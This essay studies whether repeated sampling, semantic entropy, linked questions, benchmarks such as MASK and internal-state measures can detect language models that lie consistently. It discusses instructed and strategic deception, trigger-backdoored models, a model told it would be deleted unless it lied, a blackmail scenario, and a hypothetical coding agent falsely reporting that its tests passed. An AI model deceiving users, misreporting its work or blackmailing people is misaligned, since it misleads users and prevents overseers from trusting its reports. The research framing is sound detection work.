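Li, Dai and Li tried to reverse the narrowing so that semantic entropy could catch more errors. They used two kinds of fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. The first trains the model on several wordings of the correct answer to each question. The second trains it on pairs of answer lists to favor the list with varied wording over the repetitive one.

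Both methods train a model to vary its wording, while semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies. The researchers found that the training made outputs more varied in general, but made their meanings diverge mainly when the model was wrong. A plausible explanation is that a model that has learned the answer can begin a sentence in several ways and still give the same fact. If it hasn't learned the answer, a different opening may lead to a different one.

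The experiments covered three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, each tested on TriviaQA, SQuAD and NQ-Open. The table averages the results over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

| Fine-tuning | Average AUROC of semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.712 |
| Ordinary | 0.736 |
| Several wordings per answer | 0.749 |
| Preference for varied lists | 0.746 |
| Both diversity methods | 0.761 |

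The combined method raised the average by 0.049, but ordinary fine-tuning alone accounts for about half of that. The benefit also varied, and for Mistral-7B on SQuAD, each diversity method used alone did worse than ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can also change which questions a model gets wrong, so these scores may not measure detection of the same errors.

The method can help only where the model can produce answers that differ in meaning. If it has firmly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, training it to vary its wording may produce "Sydney", "It's Sydney" and "The capital is Sydney", and the semantic entropy will still be zero.

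## Could a deliberately misleading system keep its answers consistent?

A deliberately misleading system could, in principle, keep its answers consistent. Training can make a model repeat a false answer without anyone intending to mislead, and a model can be just as consistent when the falsehood serves a purpose. A lie here means an answer that a system chooses in order to cause a false belief, despite having information that contradicts that belief. If the model strongly favours one lie, nearly every sample will contain it. Ten matching answers may therefore be no evidence against a lie, even though they are good evidence against guessing.

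It is much less clear how consistent models' lies are in practice. Researchers have mostly studied lies they instructed the model to tell, and they have rarely counted how often the model repeats the same lie.

### Why samples are not like separate suspects

Police question suspects separately because people find it hard to invent the same story independently. Suppose two suspects claim to have spent the evening together in a restaurant. If they did, both should remember who paid. If they made up the restaurant and never discussed the bill, each has to invent an answer, and the two answers will often differ. Matching answers are therefore evidence for the story, unless the suspects rehearsed them.

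Ten samples drawn in separate requests can give the same false answer even though none has access to the others. They come from the same weights and the same prompt, so whatever makes the model prefer a certain false answer in one sample is present in all ten. Burglars questioned separately invent different details because they are different people. Sampling is more like interviewing a single suspect ten times and wiping his memory after each interview. If "Sydney" is the lie that occurs to him in the first interview, it will probably occur to him in the other nine.

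A model can start to favour a particular lie before it begins its reply. In *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025), researchers told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to lie about the capital of Australia, and tracked which token each layer favoured. The model had already partly formed its lie while processing the formatting tokens just before its reply. When a model answers without reasoning first, this part of the computation is the same in every sample, apart from rounding, because random sampling hasn't started yet. Sampling can still produce different lies, but only if the model gives several lies a reasonable probability.

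Separate interviews also work in large part because the interviewer can ask unexpected questions, such as who paid the bill. An investigator can ask a model linked questions too, but that tests something different from repeating one question.

### A calculation with three explanations

Suppose a model gives the same answer to a question ten times. It may have learned the right answer and be reporting it honestly, it may be guessing, or it may be telling a fixed lie. The priors and the chances of a match in this table are invented.

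| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of ten matching answers | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest knowledge | 70% | 0.90 | 93.0% |
| Guessing | 25% | 0.01 | 0.4% |
| Fixed lie | 5% | 0.90 | 6.6% |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule. For the lie, the value is 0.05 × 0.90 / 0.6775, or 6.6%, where 0.6775 is the overall chance of ten matching answers.

A lie is now slightly more probable than before, although nothing suspicious has happened. Guessing has almost dropped out, and the other two explanations have taken over its share in proportion to their own. The odds between them are the same as at the start:

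$$\frac{P(\text{lie} \mid \text{match})}{P(\text{honest} \mid \text{match})} = \frac{0.05}{0.70} \times \frac{0.90}{0.90} = \frac{1}{14}.$$

A user who at first thinks a lie and an honest answer are equally likely would still think so after ten or a thousand matching answers, if both explanations predict the matches equally well.

If lies vary more between samples, so that the chance of ten matching lies is 0.3 instead of 0.9, the probability of a lie falls to 2.3%, and the odds against it rise from 14:1 to 42:1. The lies don't have to vary much for this to happen. A model that gives its most common lie in about 89% of draws would produce ten matches 30% of the time, while a chance of 0.9 corresponds to about 99% of draws. With thirty matching answers, the probability of such a lie would fall to about 0.3%. Resampling would therefore be a useful test for lies if they were reliably a little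 less stable than honest answers.

Even if lies vary in this way, disagreement would be weak evidence of a lie. When the ten answers don't all match, the probability of a lie rises from 5% to 10%, but the probability of guessing rises from 25% to 70%. A user who sees mixed answers should mainly suspect that the model doesn't know. High semantic entropy is ambiguous in the same way, and Farquhar and colleagues never claimed that their method would catch a model that misleads its users.

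### Four sources of a repeated falsehood

The calculation treats all lies alike and leaves out honest mistakes. A false answer that comes back in every sample could have at least four sources:

- *An instructed lie.* The prompt tells the model to answer falsely.
- *Role-play.* The prompt gives the model a character who lies, and the model answers as that character would.
- *A learned falsehood.* Training has taught the model a false answer, which it gives as if it were true.
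- *Strategic deception.* The model misleads because this serves a goal, without an instruction to do so.

A model that repeats a learned falsehood can be as consistent as one that lies, even though it isn't lying. If the user added this case to the table with a 0.9 chance of ten matches, seeing ten matching answers wouldn't change its odds against the fixed lie either.

In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate how likely their own answers were to be true, from 0 to 1. When told to lie, three open models, Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash, gave their lies average ratings of only 0.05 to 0.12. The researchers also tested models that others had trained to answer true-or-false questions wrongly whenever the prompt contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a woman's name. With that trigger, versions of Gemma-3-27B and Qwen2.5-72B rated their false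 answers at 0.84 and 0.87. Asad and colleagues conclude that these models behave as though they believe what they were trained to say. The difference in ratings suggests that equally false answers can come from very different states of the model, although a self-rating doesn't measure belief directly.

Strategic deception is the hardest of the four to study. In *When Thinking LLMs Lie*, Wang, Zhang and Sun (2025) say a reasoning model deceives strategically when it acknowledges the truth in its chain of thought and then chooses to depart from it because doing so serves a goal. In one experiment, they told the model in the prompt that it would be deleted if it revealed the truth and would stay in operation if it lied. This gives the model a motive, but it also comes close to telling it to lie.

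*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that it is often unclear whether researchers' test cases are really strategic deception. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds that most studies of strategic deception explicitly prompt or strongly guide the behaviour. It describes the gap between deception on instruction and deception that arises from a model's own objectives as unresolved.

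Consistency also depends on the form of the question. In their threat experiment, Wang, Zhang and Sun required yes-or-no answers, so a model that reliably lied had to give the same answer each time. A question about why a payment failed has many possible false answers, so a model's lies can vary more.

A model can also mislead by leaving something out. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) calls this strategic omission and gives the example of models that hide their true preferences in a negotiation. If ten samples all leave out the same fact, they can still agree perfectly. Neither a vote nor semantic entropy would detect the omission, because both only compare what the answers contain.

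### The case that lies should vary

There is a serious argument that lies should be less stable than honest answers. On this view, honest answers agree because they all draw on the same stored fact. Someone who knows the capital of Australia and wants to say so only has to recall it. A liar has to recall it, hold it back and invent a replacement each time. Many false answers are possible, and the question alone doesn't determine which one the liar will choose. The lie also has to fit the rest of the response, and each new attempt is another chance to choose a different story or slip into the truth.

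People tend to take longer to respond when they lie. Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, looked for a similar effect in three open reasoning models by counting the tokens in their chains of thought. They wrote 210 questions with four options each and gave the models one of three roles: a truth-teller, a liar who always says what is false, or someone who answers without regard for the truth. They analyzed 20 runs through all the questions and roles for Gemma-4-e4b, 19 for GPT-OSS-120B and 11 for Qwen-3.5-9b.

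| Model | False answers when told to lie | Reasoning tokens when truthful, compared with lying | Reasoning tokens when truthful, compared with indifference to truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-e4b | 96.3% | 10% fewer | 9% fewer |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97.3% | 51% fewer | 52% fewer |
| Qwen-3.5-9b | 97.5% | 68% fewer | 75% fewer |

The Gemma comparison includes only responses in which the model reasoned. Gemma skipped reasoning in 28% of responses as a truth-teller but only 6% as a liar, so the full difference is larger than 10%.

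In some of the chains, the choice of lie seems arbitrary. In one, Gemma wrote that it would pick option A arbitrarily, then wrote that two other options were also false, and finally answered D. Choices like that should vary from sample to sample. If a model picked evenly among three false options, ten sampled lies would all match in only about one of every 20,000 sets of ten, so ten matching answers would practically rule out this kind of lie.

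Other chains, however, suggest that a lying model could answer consistently. Gemma sometimes ranked the false options and chose the strongest, and Qwen wrote in one chain that a liar usually does better with the most plausible wrong answer. A model that looks for the most convincing lie may use many tokens and still give the same answer every time. For Australia's capital, that answer would probably be Sydney.

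Morales and colleagues analysed the length of the reasoning, not how often a model chose the same false option again. They repeated every question and published their results, so someone could probably count that from the existing data.

It is also doubtful that lying itself accounts for the extra tokens. When playing a role indifferent to truth, GPT-OSS-120B chose the correct answer 76% of the time but reasoned for about as long as when lying. Morales and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have needed the extra tokens to work out what an unusual role required, or to reconcile it with their training to be honest. In some reasoning chains, Qwen considered whether the instruction was a test of its safety rules. A model that misled for its own reasons would have no strange instruction to interpret, so its reasoning might be no longer than usual.

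A model might also vary in whether it misleads at all. In the blackmail scenario discussed earlier, Claude Opus 4.1 resorted to blackmail 86% of the time with the original prompt. Blackmail is not the same as lying, but this result shows that behaviour that serves a goal need not appear in every run. If a model lied 86% of the time and told the truth otherwise, ten samples would all contain a lie only 22% of the time, so most sets of ten would include at least one truthful answer. A user who saw the answers disagree would know that something was wrong, but not which answer to trust.

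### Entropy inside the network

If lying generally burdened a model, we might expect it to be less certain about its next token when it lies. Work by Dombrowski and Corlouer in 2024 offers some support for this. According to Kumar's *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (May 2026), they found higher-entropy token distributions in lying models. In Kumar's own measurements, the difference in entropy has no stable direction.

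Kumar used Gemma 3 models in four sizes, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, and three sets of honest and deceptive responses. One set consisted of factual questions with an instruction to answer truthfully or falsely, another of role-play, and the third of answers that contradicted the model's estimated beliefs. He measured entropy with the logit lens, which converts the hidden state at an intermediate layer into token probabilities as if that layer were the last one.

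Across twelve comparisons (four model sizes on three datasets), deceptive responses had higher entropy than honest ones in six and lower entropy in six. Seven of the differences were statistically significant, with entropy higher for deceptive responses in three and lower in four. On the factual questions, average entropy was higher for deceptive responses in the 4-billion-parameter model (3.02, compared with 2.40 for honest ones) but lower in the 27-billion-parameter model (0.09, compared with 0.21). A detector that treated high entropy as a sign of lying would therefore rate honest responses as more deceptive about half the time.

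Asad and colleagues also found that results depended on the model, using a different measure, the average probability of the tokens in a response. They tested whether less predictable wording indicated deception on DeceptionBench, a set of scenarios that pressure models to mislead. With all their prompts pooled, the AUROC was 0.86 for GPT-OSS-20B but 0.46 for Qwen3-32B and 0.40 for GLM-4.7-Flash. The last two figures are below 0.5, so these models' deceptive responses tended to have slightly more predictable wording than their other responses. The pooled prompts include both honest and dishonest instructions, so part of each figure may reflect the prompt.

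Kumar's measure describes how uncertain one layer of the network is about a single token, whereas semantic entropy measures how much complete answers differ in meaning. A model might give similar probabilities to beginning its reply with "Sydney" and with "It's Sydney", yet tell the same lie in every sample. It might also be certain to begin with "The capital is" and then name a different false city each time. Kumar's results therefore don't show that lies stay the same across samples, but they do weaken one reason to expect variation, the argument that lying must make a model less certain.

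Kumar and Morales et al. both used prompts to induce the lies, which makes it hard to separate the effect of lying from the effect of the instruction. When Kumar told the Gemma models to give false answers to factual questions, 29% to 41% of the responses, depending on the model, still contained the right answer. The probes he had trained to detect deception from the hidden states were equally accurate whether or not the model had followed the instruction. They may have been detecting the instruction to lie, which could also explain the longer chains of thought.

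### Standing by a lie

Older experiments tested consistency by challenging a model after it had given a false answer. Hofstätter, Wood and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer questions about short passages, using an automatic judge to mark the answers. They deliberately built the judge to mark correctly on most topics but to swap true and false on questions about fruit. They then asked the models "Are you sure?" and forced them to reply yes or no.

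When all its training questions were on topics other than fruit, where the judge was reliable, GPT-3.5 tended to stand by true answers and withdraw false ones. When all of them were about fruit, it tended to do the reverse, even on other topics. In one example, the passage stated that apples are round, but the model answered that they are square and insisted on this when asked whether it was sure. Nobody had trained it to defend its answers. GPT-3.5 defended its falsehoods systematically, whereas much smaller models reaffirmed their answers more or less at random.

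These models are long out of date, and the result is mainly of historical interest. It also concerns consistency within one conversation rather than across separate samples. When the user asks "Are you sure?", the false answer is already part of the conversation, and a model may say yes simply because that continues the text. A fresh sample is generated without the earlier answer, so a model could defend every lie under questioning and still produce a different one in each new conversation.

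Hofstätter and colleagues also describe models that changed their false answers when the passage changed, so that the answers still contradicted it. If a user drew ten samples from one such prompt and they all agreed, the user would learn nothing from that agreement about the model's tendency to contradict the passage.

### The missing direct test

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published test of whether semantic entropy detects strategic lies. The nearest experiments each lack something.

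Morales and colleagues repeated their questions, but they told the models to play a liar. *Rift* (2026) gave models more freedom. In a bluffing game, the model knew the answer but had to make the user believe a lie of its own choosing to win. A measure of the network's internal state separated these lies perfectly from truthful answers, but that doesn't show whether the model would invent the same lie again. The model was also still instructed to mislead.

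Asad and colleagues came closest to studying deception without instructing models to deceive. They gave models scenarios with conflicting motives or outside pressure. A separate model, GPT-5-Nano, reviewed the reasoning and answers and flagged attempts to mislead. With a neutral prompt, it flagged 47% of Qwen3-32B's responses on DeceptionBench and 27% on another benchmark, MASK. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the figures were 57% and 22%. These are rates across different scenarios, so they don't show whether a model would mislead again if given the same scenario repeatedly.

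The uninstructed cases were also less clear-cut than the instructed ones. The researchers showed Qwen and GLM their own flagged answers in a new conversation, without the original prompt, and asked how likely the answers were to be true. The average ratings ranged from 0.16 to 0.56, depending on the model and benchmark. In the same kind of check on a set of instructed lies about ethical dilemmas, Qwen and GPT-OSS gave ratings of about 0.05. Unprompted deception may therefore involve more half-truths and doubtful cases, or the monitor may have flagged some answers that weren't deceptive. Either way, it would be risky to assume that unprompted and instructed lies are equally stable.

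A direct test would need a situation that gives the model a reason to mislead without instructing it to, separate evidence that the model has the right answer, and open-ended questions with several plausible false answers. Researchers could then sample repeatedly and compare the semantic entropy of the lies with that of honest answers, guesses and learned falsehoods on similar questions. The measured values would replace the invented 0.9 and 0.3 in the calculation.

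Those values would probably depend on the question as well as the model. Sydney is an obvious false answer to a question about Australia's capital, but there is no such obvious lie about why a file went missing. Most of the recent evidence comes from open models, so it is weak evidence of how consistently the leading commercial models would lie.

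## Which further checks can separate a consistent lie from an honest answer?

Since a model may repeat a lie as reliably as the truth, it can help to ask a different question whose truthful answer would conflict with the lie. This fails when the model has a false story that fits every question, and a contradiction doesn't prove a lie, because honest models also contradict themselves by mistake. The most dependable check is to examine whatever the claim is about, but that isn't always possible.

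### Questions that share the same facts

Suppose an AI coding agent reports that it ran a suite of 240 tests and that all of them passed. In fact it ran 40 and skipped the rest. Someone who asks ten times whether the tests passed may get the same false report ten times, but the claim has consequences that other questions can probe:

- *Run time.* If each test takes half a second and they run one after another, 240 tests take two minutes and 40 take 20 seconds.
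- *Output counts.* The passed, failed and skipped tests should add up to 240, and the output should have a result line for each.
- *File contents.* The log should contain the result of any test the user names, such as number 173.

An agent that answers "20 seconds" reveals that its earlier report was false, while one that answers "two minutes" tells a second lie that can be checked against the timestamps in the log.

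If each linked question exposes the lie with probability $q$, independently of the others, then $n$ questions expose it with probability

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

With $q = 0.2$ and ten questions, the chance of exposing a lie is 0.89. Independence is the weak assumption, because an agent that has worked out one complete story can use it for every answer. The table gives the chance of exposure in three cases, and in each case a single question exposes 20% of lies. In the middle case, half of all lies come with a complete story that no question exposes, and each question has a 40% chance of exposing any other lie. In the last case, a lie is exposed by every question or by none.

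| Linked questions | Independent | Half the lies fully prepared | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 30 | 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Asking each question in a fresh copy of the conversation helps a little, since the agent can't read its earlier inventions and build on them. But every copy starts with the same false report, so the agent may invent the same story each time.

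Honest agents make mistakes too. One that contradicts itself on 5% of linked questions has a 40% chance of at least one contradiction in ten questions. The earlier calculation put the odds at 14:1 against a lie. If a liar's chance of a contradiction on each question is independent of the others, at least one contradiction lowers those odds only to about 6:1, while ten consistent answers raise them to about 78:1. A contradiction is therefore a reason to investigate, and ten consistent answers are fairly good evidence of honesty, but only if the agent had no prepared story.

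### When no false story can fit

In 1988, Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser, Joe Kilian and Avi Wigderson introduced multi-prover interactive proofs, in which linked questions come with a mathematical guarantee. Two untrusted provers try to convince a verifier that a statement is true. They can agree on any strategy in advance but can't communicate once the questions start.

In a toy version, two provers claim to have coloured each corner of a triangle red or blue so that no side joins two corners of the same colour, which is impossible. A verifier who only asks each prover whether the colouring works will hear "yes" every time. A better verifier picks a side at random, asks the first prover for the colours of both its ends, and asks the second prover for the colour of one end, also picked at random. The provers pass if the first names two different colours and the second agrees with the first.

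Whatever colouring the second prover uses, at least one side has two ends of the same colour. The verifier picks that side at least a third of the time. The first prover must then name two different colours, which contradicts the second prover's colouring at one end, and the verifier asks about that end half the time. The provers therefore fail each round with probability at least 1/6, however well they prepared. After 17 rounds with fresh random choices, the probability that the verifier has caught them is above 95%.

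Separate samples from one model resemble provers that share a strategy, so they can all repeat the same lie. Detecting it requires questions that the model can't predict and whose answers must be consistent with each other.

The guarantee also holds only if no false story is consistent. A triangle has no valid two-colouring, but a coherent story exists in which Sydney is the capital of Australia and parliament sits there. The false test report falls between these cases because a consistent fake log is possible, but the agent would have to invent 200 results and repeat them whenever anyone asked.

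### Contradictions on hard questions

*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) uses linked questions to look for deception that no prompt has encouraged. Each puzzle lists which people can contact which others. Messages can pass along a chain, contact isn't automatically two-way, and people have no contacts beyond those that follow from the list. The model must say in one word whether the first person can reach the last.

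In a linked puzzle the chain is complete, so the answer is yes. In a broken puzzle one link is missing, so the answer is no. After each broken puzzle, the researchers ask in the same conversation about a stretch half as long that contains the same gap. They compute two scores:

- The *deceptive behaviour score*, $\delta$, is based on how often a model gets the long broken puzzle wrong and the short follow-up right. The researchers treat the follow-up answer as what the model believes.
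- The *deceptive intention score*, $\rho$, compares accuracy on linked and broken puzzles of the same length. A positive score means the model leans towards calling chains complete, which the paper calls fabrication. A negative one means it leans towards calling them broken, or concealment.

Some models simply prefer the word "yes", so the researchers also ask whether the first person *cannot* reach the last and combine the results. With $L$ and $B$ for linked and broken puzzles, and $L'$ and $B'$ for their reversed versions,

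$$\rho = \frac{1}{2}\log\left[\frac{P(\text{yes} \mid L)}{P(\text{no} \mid B)} \times \frac{P(\text{no} \mid L')}{P(\text{yes} \mid B')}\right], \qquad \delta = \sqrt{\delta_{\text{direct}}\,\delta_{\text{reversed}}}.$$

They tested 16 models, none from 2026, on puzzles with 3 to 80 names. The models included Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.1-8B. For most models, both scores rose as the puzzles got longer, and models that scored high on one measure tended to have a high absolute score on the other (rank correlation above 0.7). Contradictions appeared at around 20 names for stronger models and at 5 for the small model phi-4. With ten names, $\delta$ was 0.62 for GPT-4.1-mini, 0.27 for GPT-4.1 and zero for o3-mini and o4-mini. Newer and larger models generally did better, though the intention score rose from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1.

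Wu and colleagues acknowledge that neither score is enough alone, because guessing on hard puzzles can raise $\delta$ and a systematic error can raise $\rho$. They argue that high values of both are strong evidence of deception. But a model that guesses with a bias would also score high on both. For example, a model might lose track of every long chain and then say "complete" 80% of the time, but get 90% of the short follow-ups right. Without lying, it would have an intention score of $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or 1.39, and a behaviour score of 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. Longer puzzles would make such a model lose track more often, so both scores would rise together, as they did in the experiment.

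The follow-up also comes after the first answer, so a model that finds the gap in a list of 20 names may not have known about it when it answered the question about 40.

A researcher could separate intent from difficulty by keeping the puzzle the same and changing only the reason to give a false answer. Wu and colleagues came close to this by telling GPT-4o and gemma-2-9b that the user strongly suspected a path existed. The models leaned further towards "complete", but $\delta$ barely changed. Wu and colleagues conclude in their conference slides that difficulty, not the framing of the prompt, drives this kind of self-consistency. That makes $\delta$ hard to accept as a measure of willingness to deceive.

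The chains of thought don't show whether the model was lying, either. On one 80-name puzzle, Qwen3-235B inserted a link that wasn't in the facts and treated it as given. The researchers found no stated intention to deceive. On broken puzzles of this length, the model's reasoning was less than half as long as usual when it went on to contradict itself. A model that skimmed a long list and filled in a gap would produce much the same reasoning. Resampling from just before the invented link could measure the link's effect on the answer, but it wouldn't show why the model invented it. Difficulty and biased guessing explain the findings at least as well as lying does.

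### Answers with and without pressure

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, vary the incentive to lie. Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a fact that someone can check, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A person wrote a pressure prompt for it, in which saying something false would serve some other purpose. The test then has three steps:

1. Give the model the pressure prompt and record what it states.
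2. Ask about the same fact neutrally, three times. For yes-or-no facts, add two indirect questions. If the answers agree, count them as the model's belief.
3. Compare the statement with the belief. A contradiction counts as a lie.

MASK therefore defines belief partly by whether a model's answers agree. The exception is one category of prompts that privately give the model the relevant facts and so have no belief questions (*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, 2025).

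Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Among the ten whose rates they list, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. The researchers found 86.4% agreement between the automatic labels and human ones on 150 examples. When they later asked GPT-4o whether its answer had been true, in a way meant to remove the pressure, its replies matched the labels 83.6% of the time.

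These results are better evidence of lying than those from the contact puzzles, because the pressure changes while the fact stays the same. If a model answers a question about poverty statistics correctly five times and then says the opposite in a press release, confusion probably doesn't explain the change.

The usual score is one minus the rate of lies, so evasive answers and inconsistent beliefs count in the model's favour. A model that answered honestly on 30% of examples, evaded on 50% and lied on 20% would score 80%. The post *Smarter Models Lie Less* objects to this scoring because a model could raise its score by becoming more evasive or less consistent.

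MASK scores have risen since 2025. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives honesty rates of 95.4% for that model, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It's unclear how much of the rise reflects greater honesty in ordinary use. According to Scale Labs, people wrote the prompts adversarially against particular 2024 models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the prompts may be less effective on newer models. Developers also use the benchmark to check their honesty training, as xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes.

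Models may also recognise the test. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, researchers at Google DeepMind asked several Google models whether MASK's system prompts looked like prompts from real use. Newer, larger models mostly answered no. When asked who would write such a prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro often suggested an AI safety researcher. This could bias the score in either direction, since a model might treat the prompt as fiction and play along, or behave better because the prompt looks like a test.

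Inspect Evals' software version of *MASK* can repeat an example and count it as a lie if the model lies in any of the tries. This repeated sampling helps catch a model that lies occasionally, but not one that never states its real belief.

### When the neutral answer is also false

MASK assumes that a model tells the truth when nobody gives it a reason to lie. Consider a system that has learned that Canberra is Australia's capital:

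| Neutral answers | Answer under pressure | MASK's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra each time | Canberra | Honest |
| Canberra each time | Sydney | Lie |
| Sydney each time | Sydney | Honest but inaccurate |
| Some of each | Sydney | No belief, so not a lie |

In the third row, the system misleads in both settings, so it gets the same result as a model that learned the wrong capital. This case is a concern if a system has a goal of its own, because it would then have a motive to mislead even when the prompt doesn't supply one.

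*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, examines a related problem. It describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault and can tell when a thief has stolen the diamond and tampered with the camera. Researchers train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions using the AI's internal state, but they can train it only on cases where humans know the right answer.

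That training could score two reporters equally well: one that translates the AI's internal information into answers, and one that predicts what a human would believe after watching the camera. Their answers differ only when something fools the human, which is when the user needs help.

Penalising a reporter for contradicting itself might catch one that imitates a careless human, but not one that imitates a careful human. The penalty would apply if the reporter said both that the diamond was in the vault and that someone had carried it out. But a careful human who trusts the camera will say that the diamond is there, that nobody has moved it and that the alarm had no reason to sound. These answers are consistent but false. An honest reporter could even do worse on this check, because its answers might sometimes conflict if the AI's concepts don't translate neatly into human ones.

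The report searches for a worst case that defeats each proposal. It shows why passing every consistency check doesn't prove that the answers reflect what the system knows. It doesn't show that training would usually produce the human-imitating reporter, and such a reporter needn't intend to deceive anyone.

### Looking for conflict inside the network

If answers can't reveal the difference, the hidden states might. Petr Nyoma's *Rift* (June 2026) proposes that a model which knows the truth and says something else is in a state of conflict, and that its hidden states are then harder to compress. At each layer, the hidden states for all the tokens form a table of numbers. A standard decomposition splits this table into directions, each with a singular value $\sigma_i$ that measures its strength. The residual rank is the share left over after the eight strongest:

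$$RR = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{8} \sigma_i}{\sum_i \sigma_i}.$$

Nyoma trained GPT-2 small, a very old model, to answer questions correctly by default but wrongly when the prompt contained a trigger. As a control, he trained a second copy on the same wrong answers but never on the right ones. This was meant to distinguish the effects of a conflict between right and wrong answers from the effects of simply giving wrong ones.

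| Model | Trigger in the prompt | Answer | Residual rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to lie on a trigger | No | Right | 0.076 |
| Trained to lie on a trigger | Yes | Wrong | 0.165 |
| Trained only on wrong answers | No | Wrong | 0.077 |

The triggered lies have a higher residual rank than the other answers, as the theory predicts. But they are also the only answers with a trigger in the prompt, and the other two rows are almost identical, so the trigger text itself could have raised the rank. Nyoma could test this by adding the same text to prompts for a model that had learned to ignore it.

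He then told three small instruction-following models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, to play a character who says false things. In every pair of answers to the same question, the lie had the higher residual rank. A longer prompt can also raise residual rank, so in one experiment he padded the honest prompts with repeated filler until they were as long as the lying prompts. The lies still scored higher on all 20 questions. But repeated filler is simpler than a story about a fictional character, so the prompts still differed in complexity.

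The bluffing game from the previous section is a stronger test, because the model invented its own lie and the comparison prompt asked it to help a teammate. The separation stayed perfect even when the model also had instructions to sound natural. But for one of the two models, Phi-3-mini, this result comes from only 11 questions. With no errors in 11 pairs, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 24%.

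The measure may also be detecting the instruction to deceive, as Kumar's probes may have done. Nyoma kept only questions on which the model lied. Any truthful answers the model gave despite that instruction would make a useful control. A high residual rank on them would suggest that the measure was detecting the instruction rather than the lie.

Most of *Rift*'s tests also start with one honest answer and one lie, and the method picks out the lie, but a user normally has only one answer. If the user draws two and both are lies, rejecting the one with the higher score still leaves a lie. On Phi-3-mini, the scores of lies and honest answers to simple facts didn't overlap, so a fixed threshold would have worked there. On the smallest model, however, ordinary mistakes also had a raised residual rank.

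*Rift* doesn't test a model trained to hide the signal. Adding the direction that separated honest from deceptive states never turned a right answer into a plausible lie, and removing it never restored the truth. Other methods have had more effect on what models say. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports raising Llama-3.3-70B's honesty score on MASK from 53.6% to as much as 81.2% by altering its internal activity.

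### What counts as a real example of deception

Researchers need to test a detector on answers they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* gives three main reasons why such examples are hard to find.

Some apparent deception may be a reflex, as when an opossum plays dead without any theory about what predators think. Nyoma's triggered GPT-2 and a model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may be doing something similar. A detector that finds these cases might miss a system that lies because of what it expects the user to believe.

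The second difficulty is role-play. In one MASK scenario, the model plays a secret service agent, and the president questions it about a security breach. In its denial, Gemini 2.5 Pro described its own posture and steady gaze, as if writing a scene in a novel. MASK would label this a lie, but the model may not have been trying to deceive anyone.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it was very hard to get any other answer about its identity. But after MASK prompts, telling it to stop role-playing almost always brought back its usual identity. If the first prompt really changed the model's view of itself, then "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake, even though it contradicts the model's answers elsewhere. This is a problem for any method that assumes a belief found in one conversation also holds in another.

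Questioning a model may not reveal what it believes if the model is keeping up a lie. Reading the chain of thought can help when the model states a plan to deceive there. However, a detector developed only on such cases might learn to recognise the stated plan and miss lies without one.

A detector whose only examples of lies were role-played might still catch strategic ones, but *Rift*'s perfect scores can't establish that, and neither could any number of further role-played examples.

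### Checking the claim itself

A simpler check for the user with the suspicious test report is to run the tests. This takes two minutes, and the result doesn't depend on what the agent believes or how well it has prepared. A false report wouldn't show that the agent lied, since it might have misread the output. Often that doesn't matter, because the user mainly wants to know whether the software works.

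Outside verification works only if a person or program can observe what the claim is about and the system doesn't control the evidence. A log that the agent could have edited counts only as another statement by the agent, as does the agent's description of a log that nobody else opens. The check must also test the specific claim. Rerunning 240 tests shows whether they pass today, but it doesn't show whether the agent ran them yesterday or whether the software has bugs that the tests don't cover.

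A company that can't afford to check all of an agent's reports can still check a random sample. If 20 of the reports are false and the company reruns a random 10% of all the reports, it has an 88% chance of catching at least one false one. This works even if the agent tells the same flawless story every time, as long as it can't predict which reports the company will check.

For some claims, no such check exists yet. Nobody can verify a forecast for 2040 today, and experts may need months to assess a complicated proof. There is also no file to open or test to rerun that would settle whether a system's denial of a hidden goal is true.
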